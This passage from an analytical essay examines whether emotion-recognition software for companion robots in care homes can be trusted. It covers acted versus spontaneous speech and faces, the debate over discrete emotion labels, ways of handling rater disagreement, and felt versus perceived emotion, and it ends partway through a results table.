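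Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, had a better chance of finding differences in the pattern. They assembled 1,877 single-sentence clips, 643 posed and 1,234 spontaneous, from 23 datasets in five European languages. For the acoustic comparison, they took 428 clips expressing anger, fear, happiness or sadness, grouped them by how strong the emotion sounded, and measured 13 properties of the voice. They then tested whether the differences between emotions in each property were the same in posed and spontaneous speech.

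Posed and spontaneous speech differed on five of the 13 acoustic properties in clips of mild emotion, and on three in clips of medium-strength emotion. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 26 tests, so at least some of the eight are probably real. Mildly happy speakers, for example, used a wider pitch range when posing. Mildly angry speakers produced more voiced stretches per second, a rough measure of speech rate, when the anger was spontaneous. In moderately sad speech, loudness varied more in the spontaneous clips.

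Juslin and colleagues found no reliable difference in the other 18 tests. Happy speech was higher in pitch than sad speech whether or not the speaker was acting. Some groups were small, with only 11 spontaneous clips of mild fear, so the analysis could have missed differences. It also excluded intense clips because there were too few. The evidence supports broad similarity between acted and spontaneous speech in the cues for these emotions, with exceptions in some cues that a recogniser might well use.

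### Laughter, crying and faces

People also express emotion without words, and residents who can no longer speak much may do so more than most. Anikin and Lima (2018), in *Perceptual and acoustic differences between authentic and acted nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, compared 362 acted sounds with 427 authentic ones. When 154 listeners judged 278 of them, half of each kind, they told acted from authentic with 65% accuracy. They did best on achievement, anger, fear and pleasure, the emotions for which acted and authentic sounds also differed most acoustically. For amusement, disgust and sadness, the two kinds were harder to tell apart and differed relatively little acoustically.

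Among these sounds, higher and more variable pitch was a sign of authenticity, whereas in the radio speech more variable pitch was a sign of acting. *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying* also found that listeners rated acted laughs and cries as less arousing than real ones. So no single correction, such as assuming that actors overdo it, would make acted data a good substitute for spontaneous data. Kamiloğlu and Sauter, in *Posed and spontaneous nonverbal vocalizations of positive emotions*, add that whether listeners recognise the posed or the spontaneous version better depends on the emotion.

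Faces fit the stereotype of exaggerated acting more closely. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, showed 124 people a selection from 162 short videos, 108 posed and 54 spontaneous. The viewers recognised the posed expressions better, by a large margin of 0.91 standard deviations. They also rated the posed expressions as more intense (4.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Across the videos, the more intense an expression looked, the more accurately people identified it.

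Krumhuber and colleagues did not match the posed and spontaneous faces for intensity, so we cannot conclude that intensity caused the whole difference in recognition. The labels may also have contributed. In the spontaneous databases, people watched videos or did tasks designed to produce a particular emotion. If a film meant to disgust someone made them laugh, a viewer who saw amusement would have been right about the face but wrong according to the label.

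Studies of single expressions agree with Krumhuber and colleagues. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements Reveals the Left Side* reports that the mouth moves faster and further in a posed smile than in a spontaneous one. In *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions*, viewers saw more sadness and surprise in posed faces than in genuine ones, but no such difference for amusement. Sadness was therefore easier to see in posed faces, although it was harder to hear in the acted radio clips. A robot with both a camera and a microphone could learn opposite errors from acted faces and voices.

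### Strong and mild expression

Differences in emotional intensity, more than acting itself, may explain many of these findings. Researchers usually ask actors for strong emotions, whereas people recorded in discussions or interviews mostly express mild ones. The psychologist Robert Plutchik pictured the emotions as a cone, with a neutral state at the tip and the emotions spreading apart as they grow stronger. If he was right, mild irritation and mild sadness will be harder to tell apart by voice than fury and grief, whether or not the speaker is acting.

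Juslin and colleagues asked 17 people to choose among eight emotions and "other" for each of 60 spontaneous clips. Other raters had already judged how emotional each clip sounded.

| Strength of expression | Listeners choosing the commonest answer | Agreement between pairs of listeners | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 46% | 28% | 0.17 |
| Medium | 58% | 42% | 0.33 |
| Intense | 72% | 59% | 0.43 |

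Agreement of 72% is about as high as the recognition rates that earlier reviews found for posed speech, which was mostly intense. Juslin and colleagues conclude that strong spontaneous expression conveys distinct emotions about as well as posed expression, and that earlier studies found spontaneous expression vague because they mostly sampled mild speech.

The effect of intensity is convincing, but the comparison with posed speech is weaker because the experiment included no posed clips. The 72% measures agreement, because for many clips nobody knew what the speaker felt. Sixteen of the 20 intense clips came from one collection of documentaries, television programmes and similar material found online, which may favour dramatic moments. Listeners heard anger or sadness in over two thirds of their answers to the intense clips and happiness in only 3%, so the finding is mostly about anger and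 sadness. It is also somewhat circular, since raters may judge a voice "very emotional" partly because they can easily tell what the emotion is. Still, earlier work with actors, including Juslin and Laukka's, also found that strong portrayals are easier to recognise than weak ones.

Intensity does not fully explain the difference between posed and spontaneous speech. In a study by Juslin and colleagues, 32 listeners rated spontaneous clips as more genuine than posed clips of matched intensity, at 3.45 versus 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers had expected no difference. The intense clips were also the most convincing on average, which counts against the idea that listeners recognize acting by its exaggeration.

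Juslin and colleagues picked the passages of spontaneous speech that seemed most likely to contain emotion, and their posed clips were still only moderately more intense. The difference of 0.39 standard deviations means that in a random pair of one posed and one spontaneous clip, the posed clip would sound more emotional about 61% of the time. Ordinary talk, without that selection, must be milder. Batliner and Huber, in *Speaker Characteristics and Emotion Classification*, observe that most real-life recordings are neutral. None of this evidence comes from care homes, but it would be surprising if conversation over breakfast or during a change of dressing were much more dramatic than a talk show.

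A companion robot would therefore mostly encounter the kind of expression on which pairs of listeners agreed 28% of the time. Some of that disagreement arose because the listeners were Swedish and most knew little French or German, the languages of many clips. But a robot that looks for early signs of loneliness or low mood needs to interpret these mild cases. The most common answers to the mild clips were contentment and boredom, which together made up 40% of all responses, and neither is a class in the usual IEMOCAP benchmark.

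Agreement among IEMOCAP's raters is similar to that for spontaneous speech. Their kappa of 0.27 over all turns lies between the values for mild and medium spontaneous speech, and their 0.40 over the labelled turns is close to the value for intense speech. The comparison is rough, because IEMOCAP's raters also saw the actors and knew the preceding conversation. Still, it suggests that selecting turns contributes at least as much as acting to making emotion clearer in the test than in ordinary speech.

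### The case for using actors

Researchers who use actors can place microphones and cameras where they need them, balance the number of angry and sad recordings, and have different people speak the same sentence. *Good vibrations*, a review of vocal expressions of positive emotions, notes that acted recordings also allow more accurate acoustic measurement. With spontaneous speech, a difference between an angry clip and a sad one may come from the speaker, the words or the room rather than the emotion. In the radio studies, the angry and sad fragments contained different words, so Jürgens and colleagues could not compare pitch variation between emotions.

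Privacy also makes spontaneous expression harder to record and share. Jürgens and colleagues used radio clips of grief and anger without the speakers' consent. They could not identify the speakers to ask them, and judged the use acceptable because the clips were too short to reveal who was speaking. Juslin and colleagues found 45 potentially suitable datasets but could use only 23, partly because copyright and privacy restrictions prevented sharing. These problems would be worse in a care home, where useful recordings would capture residents when they are frightened, in pain or confused. Some residents could not give informed consent, and their voices and faces would be recognisable. No ethics committee should allow an experimenter to frighten an 85-year-old to record strong spontaneous fear. Actors know what they are agreeing to, and when researchers may freely share the recordings, other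 laboratories can check the results.

Defenders of acting also question how spontaneous everyday expression is. People sound delighted with presents they dislike and stay polite when they are furious. Juslin and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree for this reason, and even the radio interviewees were speaking to a reporter. But everyday performance is often meant to hide a feeling, as when a resident puts on a cheerful voice for her son, whereas an actor portraying sadness is trying to make it noticeable. Learning to recognise the actor's display would not obviously help anyone see through the resident's.

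Two of IEMOCAP's creators, Busso and Narayanan, offer the most developed defence of acted corpora. In *Recording audio-visual emotional databases from actors*, they accept that many of these corpora sound unlike real life but blame the way researchers made them. Typically, someone with no acting experience had to read an isolated sentence, perhaps one with no emotional meaning, and make it sound angry, which actors don't train to do. They recommend dialogues long enough for feelings to develop, situations that make sense of the emotion, rehearsal with experienced performers, and a mixture of scripts and improvisation. IEMOCAP was their example of this approach.

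Several of the findings above support the view that exaggeration comes more from how researchers elicit acted expressions than from acting itself. The radio re-enactments came from long passages with context, and they showed none of the expected increase in arousal. Jürgens and colleagues likewise attribute the exaggeration in earlier studies to the design of those studies. For faces, *Expression Authenticity* concludes from earlier research that intensity depends more on how researchers elicit an expression than on whether it is genuine. A director can also ask actors for mild emotions, such as slight annoyance.

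Busso and Narayanan's preference for trained actors has weaker support. In the 2015 study, listeners recognised anger, fear and joy as acted more often when the speakers were professional actors than when they were untrained. A good method may reduce the gap between acted and spontaneous expression, but Busso and Narayanan did not measure what remained. They judged IEMOCAP closer to natural expression than earlier acted corpora because of its design and the raters' agreement, without comparing it with spontaneous recordings. They acknowledged that the connection between acted and real-life material still needed to be established.

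### A shared idea of how anger should sound

Batliner and Huber argue that acting draws on a shared concept of how someone behaves when angry or sad. The performance works because the actor and the audience both know the concept. In real life, it may be unclear whether a person is angry at all, and people have no agreed way of expressing anger, so one resident may shout, another may become very courteous, and a third may stop eating. Better directing would not entirely remove this objection to acted data.

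Improvising actors choose their own words, but they still rely on conventions for expressing emotion, because they have to make a partner and an onlooker understand that, for example, the character is furious about a lost suitcase. IEMOCAP's labels come from observers, who presumably know the same conventions. High agreement between actors and observers may partly reflect those conventions, and a recogniser that reproduces the observers' labels may have learned the conventions too.

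The listening experiments limit this argument. Romanians and Indonesians kept the advantage in recognising acted anger, which suggests that the acting did not rely on a purely German convention. Listeners also did better than chance on strong spontaneous speech, so actors are not the only people who produce recognisable patterns. The acting conventions seem to resemble what many people do when an emotion is strong. The objection is stronger for mild states, which have fewer obvious shared signs, and for residents who show distress in their own way.

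The purpose of the recordings also matters. *Vocal markers of emotion* (Scherer, 2013) defends portrayals as especially useful for studying how listeners attribute emotion to a voice. It distinguishes this from diagnosing a "true" underlying emotion, which remains elusive. By that standard, IEMOCAP suits research on perceived emotion quite well, but a robot's report on a resident's mental state is much closer to diagnosis.

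### How large the gap is

The gap between acted and spontaneous speech looks modest for strong anger and sadness. Acting affects melody and voice quality in ways that listeners often miss, but most of the cues measured so far distinguish the emotions in the same direction in both. Acted data therefore have some value, but this evidence does not justify treating an actor's voice as interchangeable with a resident's, because the remaining differences vary from one emotion to another. The gap is larger for posed faces.

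The bigger difference is that actors produce clear expressions on request, while people's everyday expressions are mostly faint. A recogniser could therefore match the labels on acted speech for valid reasons and still have little training on the faint expressions a companion robot would mostly encounter. Premise 2 is roughly right for intense expression but largely unsupported for mild expression.

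Better acted corpora could close part of this gap. Juslin and colleagues would accept portrayals if listeners cannot tell them from spontaneous expressions and if their acoustic cues follow the same pattern as the spontaneous ones for each emotion. Busso and Narayanan report neither check for IEMOCAP. A robot maker that wanted to rely on acted recordings could run both checks on quiet, low-intensity portrayals by older speakers, but it would need some spontaneous recordings of older people for comparison.

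## Whether discrete emotion labels describe what people express

A recogniser trained on actors or on anyone else also depends on premise 3, that its labels name states that people express in distinguishable ways. Psychologists have argued about this for over half a century, mostly using evidence from faces. That evidence applies directly to robots with cameras. It applies less directly to software that analyses only speech, where the finding that strong anger and strong sadness sound different also matters.

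### What basic emotion theory predicts

The usual lists of emotion labels go back to the psychologist Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory, which holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise evolved, and that people everywhere make and recognise the same expression for each. According to the theory, for example, angry people lower their brows, widen their eyes and tighten their lips.

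Ekman and later defenders of the theory expect expressions to vary around a typical pattern, so not everyone will scowl every time they are angry. They attribute larger departures to something other than the emotion, such as a custom against showing anger to guests. Dacher Keltner, one of those defenders, has co-written that no set of facial or vocal cues matches an emotion one-to-one. But the theory still predicts that scowls are common in anger and uncommon otherwise, and a recogniser that outputs "angry" depends on both being true.

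In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) review the evidence linking expressions to emotions. They assess reliability, which is how often an expression appears when the emotion is present, and specificity, which is how rarely it appears when the emotion is absent. They also assess whether both results generalise across studies, situations and populations, including remote societies with little exposure to Western culture. Following earlier researchers, they count rates of 70–90% as strong evidence, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. They also ask for validity, meaning independent evidence that the person is in the emotional state in question, and note that studies almost never provide it.

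Reliability is the probability that a person scowls when angry. A robot needs the probability that a person is angry when scowling, which also depends on specificity and on how often the person is angry.

### How often angry people scowl

Lisa Feldman Barrett's often-quoted figure for how often people scowl when angry varies by source. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes her as saying about 25% of the time. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30% for adults in urban cultures, and Pocket's essay *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives 35%, counting partial scowls. All three figures fall in the weak band.

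The fullest numbers come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In a typical study, experimenters induce an emotion, ask people what they felt and code their facial movements from video. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 people, in which the predicted expression appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average of 13% when counting only complete expressions and 23% when including partial ones. They also found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression. They concluded that the six emotions studied do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

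Witkower, Rule and Tracy, in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects previously reported in social and personality psychology. They also objected to some of Durán and Fernández-Dols's exclusions, such as leaving studies of "amusement" out of the main analysis of happiness and setting aside designs that compare a person with themselves at different moments. Witkower and colleagues expect the association to be even larger with these included.

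Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected, but one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other (0.30²), which is little help in judging a single face.

A hypothetical example shows how well a robot could infer anger from scowls. Suppose a resident is angry in 5% of the moments the robot samples and scowls in 30% of those. She also scowls in 5% of the other moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. In 1,000 samples, there would be 15 angry scowls and about 48 others, so 24% of her scowls would indicate anger. If she scowled in only 1% of the other moments, 61% would. In both cases, a robot that relied on scowls would miss 70% of her angry moments.

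The answer therefore depends on specificity, which most studies of spontaneous expression have not reported, and Barrett and colleagues could not give an overall estimate of it. The individual cases they describe are discouraging. Researchers long treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, as a sign of genuine happiness. Among judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 produced one in a first study and 25 of 119 in a second. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

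Infants are a closer parallel to some residents because they also cannot say what they feel. In a 1983 study, seven-month-olds scowled when an experimenter took a biscuit away, and the researchers called the expression anger. Members of the same team later decided that these facial movements showed general distress.

The robot in Hefei uses physiological signals as well as facial expressions, but these signals have much the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and that it also rises in other emotions. Combinations of bodily signals do separate emotions within individual studies, but these combinations have tended to differ between studies.

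### Longer lists and smaller parts

Some defenders of distinct expressions think six categories are too few. Keltner, Alan Cowen and others argue for 20 or more that shade into one another, with the voice and posture contributing as well as the face. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan. A neural network measured 36 facial actions and other face-related movements once a second and averaged them over each video. The researchers found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished what people felt, twice the number of emotions on the classic list.

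This is better evidence than a set of posed photographs. But a pattern across tens of thousands of videos can still be too weak to label individual videos correctly, as with the correlation of 0.30. An earlier, similar analysis by Cowen, Keltner and others of about six million online videos from 144 countries found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. In that study, the researchers knew roughly what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display, but not what the people in it felt.

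In a study of over seven million online images that Barrett and colleagues describe, Srinivasan and Martinez found 17 distinct facial configurations associated with happiness and five with anger. With enough examples, a recogniser can learn this variation within a category, but it has difficulty when some of the configurations for happiness also appear in embarrassment or politeness. A larger network does not help if the face is the same in both cases.

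Appraisal theorists link the parts of an expression to appraisals, which are a person's evaluations of an event, for instance as unexpected, unpleasant or beyond their control. According to Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, particular appraisals directly produce particular elements of an expression, and observers infer the appraisals before they name an emotion. If this is right, a robot might do better to report that something seems to be obstructing the resident than to guess between "angry" and "sad".

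The evidence for individual facial movements is not yet strong either. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, researchers showed people short films and tested whether the emotions they reported predicted each of 20 facial movements. They found a significant relationship for three: raising the inner brows, tightening the eyelids and raising the upper lip.

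Acted recordings do not necessarily fit the theory any better. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that people had rated for 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had a facial pattern with even moderate reliability and specificity. People also judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenarios. Busso and Narayanan recommended this kind of detailed scenario to make acting more natural. Such scenarios may well do that, but they also seem to make the performances harder to sort into discrete emotions. Ordinary people show a similar pattern when asked to act. The volunteers in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* could copy photographs of all the standard expressions, but when they had only a scenario to work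 from, the intended emotion came through most clearly only for happiness and surprise.

In *Beyond right and wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) tried to reconcile basic emotion theory with Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. In Barrett's theory, emotions such as anger are variable categories that people assemble from bodily states, context and learned concepts. They proposed that basic emotion theory mainly explains the body's response to an event and Barrett's theory explains the feeling. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett's side rejected this division, saying that it misrepresents their theory. The *Author Reply* (2026) in a debate in *Emotion Review* goes further than either. It defends the view that cycles of pursuing goals explain most of what people call emotions, and that science could do without the category of emotion.

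What the participants accept matters more to a robot maker than their disagreement. Van Heijst and colleagues, who see merit in basic emotion theory, write that a smile can go with many different feelings. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review that cites both sides of the meta-analysis dispute, describes the link between faces and feelings as above chance but weak and variable. Premise 3 is defensible as a claim about tendencies. A product that gives a resident a single emotion label at a particular moment relies on a much stronger version, which the main defenders of distinct expressions do not claim.

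### How a short list produces agreement

Decades of experiments found that people agree about what faces express, which is odd if the link is this loose. Barrett and colleagues discuss a 2002 meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants. When people judged faces from their own culture, average agreement with the expected emotion ranged from about 72% to 93%, depending on the emotion. But 83 of the 87 experiments relied entirely on forced choice, in which participants match faces to a few words or stories that the experimenter supplies.

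Srinivasan and Martinez let people label faces with any word they liked. For the six faces closest to the standard expressions, the expected word or a synonym made up 25% to 49% of the answers. The faces and participants differed from those in the older experiments, so the gap in agreement can't all be attributed to the method. Still, giving people a short list of words to choose from is known to raise agreement in several ways.

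When participants choose from a fixed list of emotion words, they can find the intended answer by elimination. If the options are happiness, anger, fear and sadness, anyone who can tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one will get happiness right, because it is the only pleasant word. Participants also tend to choose words they have not used on earlier faces, which helps them match each face to its intended word even if they had no idea at the start. A list also keeps people from giving answers they would otherwise give. With different stories or options, participants have called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled". One experimenter restricted the words on offer and got people to agree that a frowning face showed fear.

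Free answers are hard to score because someone has to decide whether "fed up" counts as anger. Ekman also objected that faces did not evolve to stand for particular words. The lower figures from free answers therefore probably understate what people perceive, much as the higher ones overstate it.

Forced choice does not produce agreement everywhere, either. Penn State's *Chapter 9* describes research by Crivelli and colleagues in which people picked which of five photographs showed anger. Among Spaniards, 91% chose the scowl, compared with only 7% of Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, who most often chose the wide-eyed gasp that is supposed to show fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study conducted in Tanzania, likewise found little evidence that people perceive the same emotions in faces everywhere. The list of emotion labels seems to work best for people who already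 share the ideas behind it.

IEMOCAP's raters had more freedom in choosing labels than most participants in these experiments, but researchers later cut the labels down to a short list of four. The answer key and the software then use the same four words, so we can't tell from their agreement whether a fifth word would have been better.

### Two remarks in a care home

Two invented remarks illustrate this. In the first, a resident who is tired and in pain after her hip kept her awake all night tells the person bringing her tea, "Just leave it there. I'll see to it after." In the second, a widow who is both grieving and amused talks about her husband's funeral a week afterwards, saying with a half laugh, "He'd have hated those hymns. He'd have walked out."

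Of the usual four classes, "sad" is perhaps the least bad choice for the first remark, but it might lead the robot to offer company or music when the resident needs someone to look at her painkillers. A camera could make things worse, because software that has "angry" on its list but not "pain" could easily label pain as anger. In a chart of typical expressions published by Keltner and colleagues, four of the five movements for anger (lowering the brows, raising the chin, and tightening and pressing the lips) are also listed for pain.

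The probability the software reports offers little protection against a missing label. In the earlier softmax example, sadness had a score of 2 and a probability of 67%. Suppose the developers add "pain" to the list and it gets a score of 3. The recording and the other scores are unchanged, but sadness falls to 24% and pain gets 64%. The original 67% only measured sadness relative to the two other labels on the list.

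A longer list would therefore help with the first remark if it contained the right word and the developers had enough examples of it. It would not help much with the second, because two words from even the shortest list are both correct. Such mixtures are common. *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression* reviews research in which anger often occurred with sadness, fear, disgust or surprise. It also cites a finding that "hard" emotions such as irritation tend to dominate "soft" ones such as disappointment in what people perceive. If the same is true of listeners in care homes, a resident who is mostly disappointed and slightly cross will tend to be labelled "angry".

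Researchers have proposed two main repairs. The table shows how each might record the remarks, using made-up answers from five listeners.

| What the dataset keeps | Tired and in pain | Grieving but amused |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer | sad | happy |
| Average valence and activation, from −2 to 2 | −1.2 and −1.0 | 0.0 and 0.2 |
| All five answers | sad 2, neutral 1, frustrated 1, other 1 | happy 3, sad 2 |

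### Ratings on scales

Dimensional ratings avoid the forced choice between words and show how large an error is. If the software rates the first remark's valence at −1.0 instead of −1.2, the error is small, whereas choosing "neutral" instead of "sad" is scored as completely wrong. The scales also fit some of the evidence better than the words do. Jack and colleagues had people in Britain and China label thousands of computer-generated facial movements. According to Barrett and colleagues, the results gave 62 distinct facial patterns that could be summarised as four broad ones, each with its own combination of valence, arousal (much the same as activation) and dominance.

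People's expressions also match their feelings more closely at this coarse level, at least in sport. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* studied competitive tennis players and found a correlation of 0.58 between the strength of their positive feelings after winning a point and the strength of their positive expressions. For negative feelings and expressions after losing a point, the correlation was 0.64. These are about twice the correlation that Durán and Fernández-Dols found for specific emotions. The comparison somewhat favors the scales, because a lost point is an obvious and fairly intense event, and the correlations are based on changes within the same players from point to point. Those correlations rely on the players' own ratings, but coders' judgments also showed a link. With each extra unit of positive feeling, the odds that two coders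 both saw a positive expression roughly doubled.

Low valence and low activation describe the first remark correctly but incompletely. A robot could tell staff that the resident seemed uncomfortable and subdued, without claiming that she was sad. But pain, exhaustion, grief and boredom all lie in the same region of the scales and call for different responses. Someone still has to find out which it is, and a robot that asked the resident might learn more from her answer than from her voice.

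The second remark shows a worse fault in using a single valence scale. Grief lowers the rating and amusement raises it, so the average is near zero, as it would be for a comment about the weather. More accurate software would not fix this, because a single scale cannot record a mixture of feelings. Separate ratings of pleasant and unpleasant feeling would preserve it.

### Keeping the raters' disagreement

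The other fix keeps the emotion labels but replaces the majority vote with the full spread of listeners' answers. If two of five listeners hear sadness, the training target is 40% sad, and the other answers make up the rest. In a dissertation, Chou calls for an "all-inclusive rule", under which researchers test on every clip and count every rating. In experiments on four public collections of English emotional speech, systems trained this way did better under various test conditions than systems trained on majority or plurality labels, which suggests that the minority ratings contain useful information.

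Chou also wants recognisers to be able to predict more than one emotion at a time, as they would have to for the widow's remark. However, one of the proposed methods might make them less likely to recognise her mix of emotions. It counts how often raters gave each pair of emotions to the same clip, then penalises the software during training for predicting rare pairs. This improved results on the largest collection, presumably because most rare pairs are mistakes. But grief with amusement is probably one of the rare pairs, and it may be more common in care homes than in the recordings.

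Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, apply the idea to a language model that takes in speech and text. The model writes out a probability for each emotion, and a training program rewards it according to

reward = H × (1 − D)

where D is the distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' answers, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, and H measures how much the raters disagreed, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The intention is that the model should learn most from ambiguous clips.

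Weighting by H probably has less effect than intended, because the training method next rescales the rewards for all the model's attempts at a clip to a common spread. H is the same for every attempt, so the rescaling largely cancels it. However, the model learns nothing from clips with unanimous raters, because they get no reward. Consistent with this, the average distance on MSP-Podcast, a large collection of naturalistic speech, was 0.544 with the weighting and 0.550 without it.

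Training on the majority label gave a distance of 0.580, so keeping the raters' disagreement helped only a little. Macro-F1 rose more, from 0.233 to 0.301, which is still low. On a collection of written reasoning problems, the same method cut the distance from 0.477 to 0.181. Speech is no doubt harder, but the target is also rougher because it comes from fewer answers. The reasoning problems had 100 answers each, while the two emotion collections that Wu and colleagues used had between 5 and 12. If 40% of all listeners would hear sadness in a clip, a panel of five will give sadness exactly two votes only about 35% of the time. IEMOCAP has three raters for each turn, so it can supply only a very crude target of this kind.

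More raters would fix that, but they would not supply a word missing from the list, so the resident with the sore hip would still get a mixture of "sad", "frustrated" and "other". They also would not explain the split over the widow. Three votes for happy and two for sad could mean that all five listeners heard both emotions and had to choose, or that each heard only one and they disagreed about which. Letting each listener give several answers would distinguish these cases.

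The output also needs careful wording. If the software reports "sad, 40%", it is predicting that about two listeners in five would call the resident sad. A member of staff might instead take it to mean that there is a 40% chance she is sad, or that sadness makes up part of what she feels.

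## Felt emotion and the emotion an observer perceives

Keeping every rater's answer records more of what listeners hear, but the listeners may all be wrong about what the resident feels. Premise 4 assumes that they are usually right. Even an ideal list of emotions would not establish this, because the resident and the listeners can choose different words from it.

### The actors' own ratings

In a small check on IEMOCAP, Busso and Narayanan's team had six of the ten actors watch their improvised scenes and label their own turns, using the same options as the student raters. The actors' labels matched the result of the students' vote 60% of the time on average, ranging from 44% for one actress to 79% for another. The students' individual labels matched it 79% of the time.

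This comparison again favors the students, because their own votes determined the label. With one answer from each student, their average match cannot fall below 67%, while the actors' match had no such minimum. In *The expression and perception of emotions*, Busso and Narayanan (2008) acknowledged this flaw and a second one, the omission of every turn on which the students failed to agree. The actors would probably have matched individual students less often on those turns, so leaving them out may hide some of the disagreement.

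Measured agreement also depends on which labels are merged. If an actor called a turn "excited" and the students called it "happy", the comparison counted a mismatch, although the usual benchmark merges the two. In *Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion* (2016), Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost merged them and kept 967 turns to which both the actor and the students had given at least one of five common emotions. Their figures imply that the actor's answer included the students' label on roughly three quarters of these turns. Some of the increase comes from dropping turns that fitted none of the five emotions, but 60% probably understates agreement on the benchmark's broader classes.

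Busso and Narayanan also made a fairer comparison by adding one person's answers at a time and checking whether Fleiss' kappa rose or fell. Adding an actor's answers lowered kappa in all six cases, by 0.022 on average, while adding a student's raised it by 0.009 on average. The difference is small, and two of the six students lowered kappa by more than the average actor did. On the scales of valence, activation and dominance, the actors' ratings differed from the students' no more than the students' ratings differed from one another.

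The two groups differed more in how well the list suited them. The actors chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the students, and wrote in words such as "irritation" and "curious". Similarly, in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a collection of customer-service conversations, participants occasionally reported that no label fitted their emotion, while the outside annotators never did. People may be quicker to notice a missing word when the emotion is their own.

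All of these ratings describe performances. An actor who improvises grief for a friend with cancer has not lost a friend, so the label "sad" describes the character or the effect the actor intended. Zhang and colleagues treat such a self-report as the speaker's belief about how others will perceive the display, and distinguish it from what the speaker felt. The actors also knew how the researchers had designed the recordings and were skilled at making emotions visible, which probably brought their answers closer to the students'. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how often observers are right about a resident's feelings, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

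High agreement among observers doesn't show that the speaker felt the emotion they named. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) studied 6,902 acted Italian clips, each with five listeners. A single listener named the emotion in the speaker's instructions 66.4% of the time, and the most common of the five answers matched it 79.1% of the time. On the 1,792 clips where all five listeners agreed, their answer always matched the instructions, but the speakers were trying to make that emotion clear. Giordano and colleagues stress that instructed, perceived and felt emotions differ, and recommend that researchers say which one their software predicts.

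### Recordings with both kinds of label

To study felt emotion, researchers need people who are having emotions of their own and can report them. In *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech*, Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues used recordings of 28 people playing a shooting game in teams of two, each with a friend they had brought. The experimenters provoked reactions by making monsters appear suddenly and by interfering with the mouse and keyboard. Afterwards, the players watched the recordings and rated, every ten seconds, how activated and how pleasant they had felt. Six observers rated 2,400 short stretches of the speech, with three observers rating each stretch.

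Truong and colleagues then trained one recogniser on the players' ratings and another on the observers' average ratings, and tested each against the same kind of rating for new speakers. For activation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the players' ratings and 0.55 with the observers'. For valence, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.41.

Some of this gap may come from noise in the players' ratings. The players could not pause the video, and a program had to match each rating to nearby speech. Each player was also the only judge of their own feelings, whereas averaging three observers' ratings cancels some of their individual errors. A later paper on the same recordings, *Speech-based recognition of self-reported and observed emotion in a dimensional space*, added the players' words and still found self-reported emotion much harder to recognise than observed emotion. It also found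 that averaging several observers' ratings improved performance, which supports the idea that noise explains part of the gap.

More often, a robot maker would train on observers' labels and then apply the software to what people feel. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested this in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then compared the output with speakers' own ratings in IEMOCAP and in MuSE, a collection of unacted monologues. MuSE's speakers rated themselves right after each monologue, which lasted about two minutes.

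The table shows the results for the audio model beside those from the video game. The game results are ordinary correlations, while the audio model's are concordance correlations, which also penalise ratings that are too high, too low or confined to too narrow a range.

| Recordings and scale | Observers vs speakers | Software vs observers | Software vs speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game, activation | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
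| Video game, valence | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MuSE, activation | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

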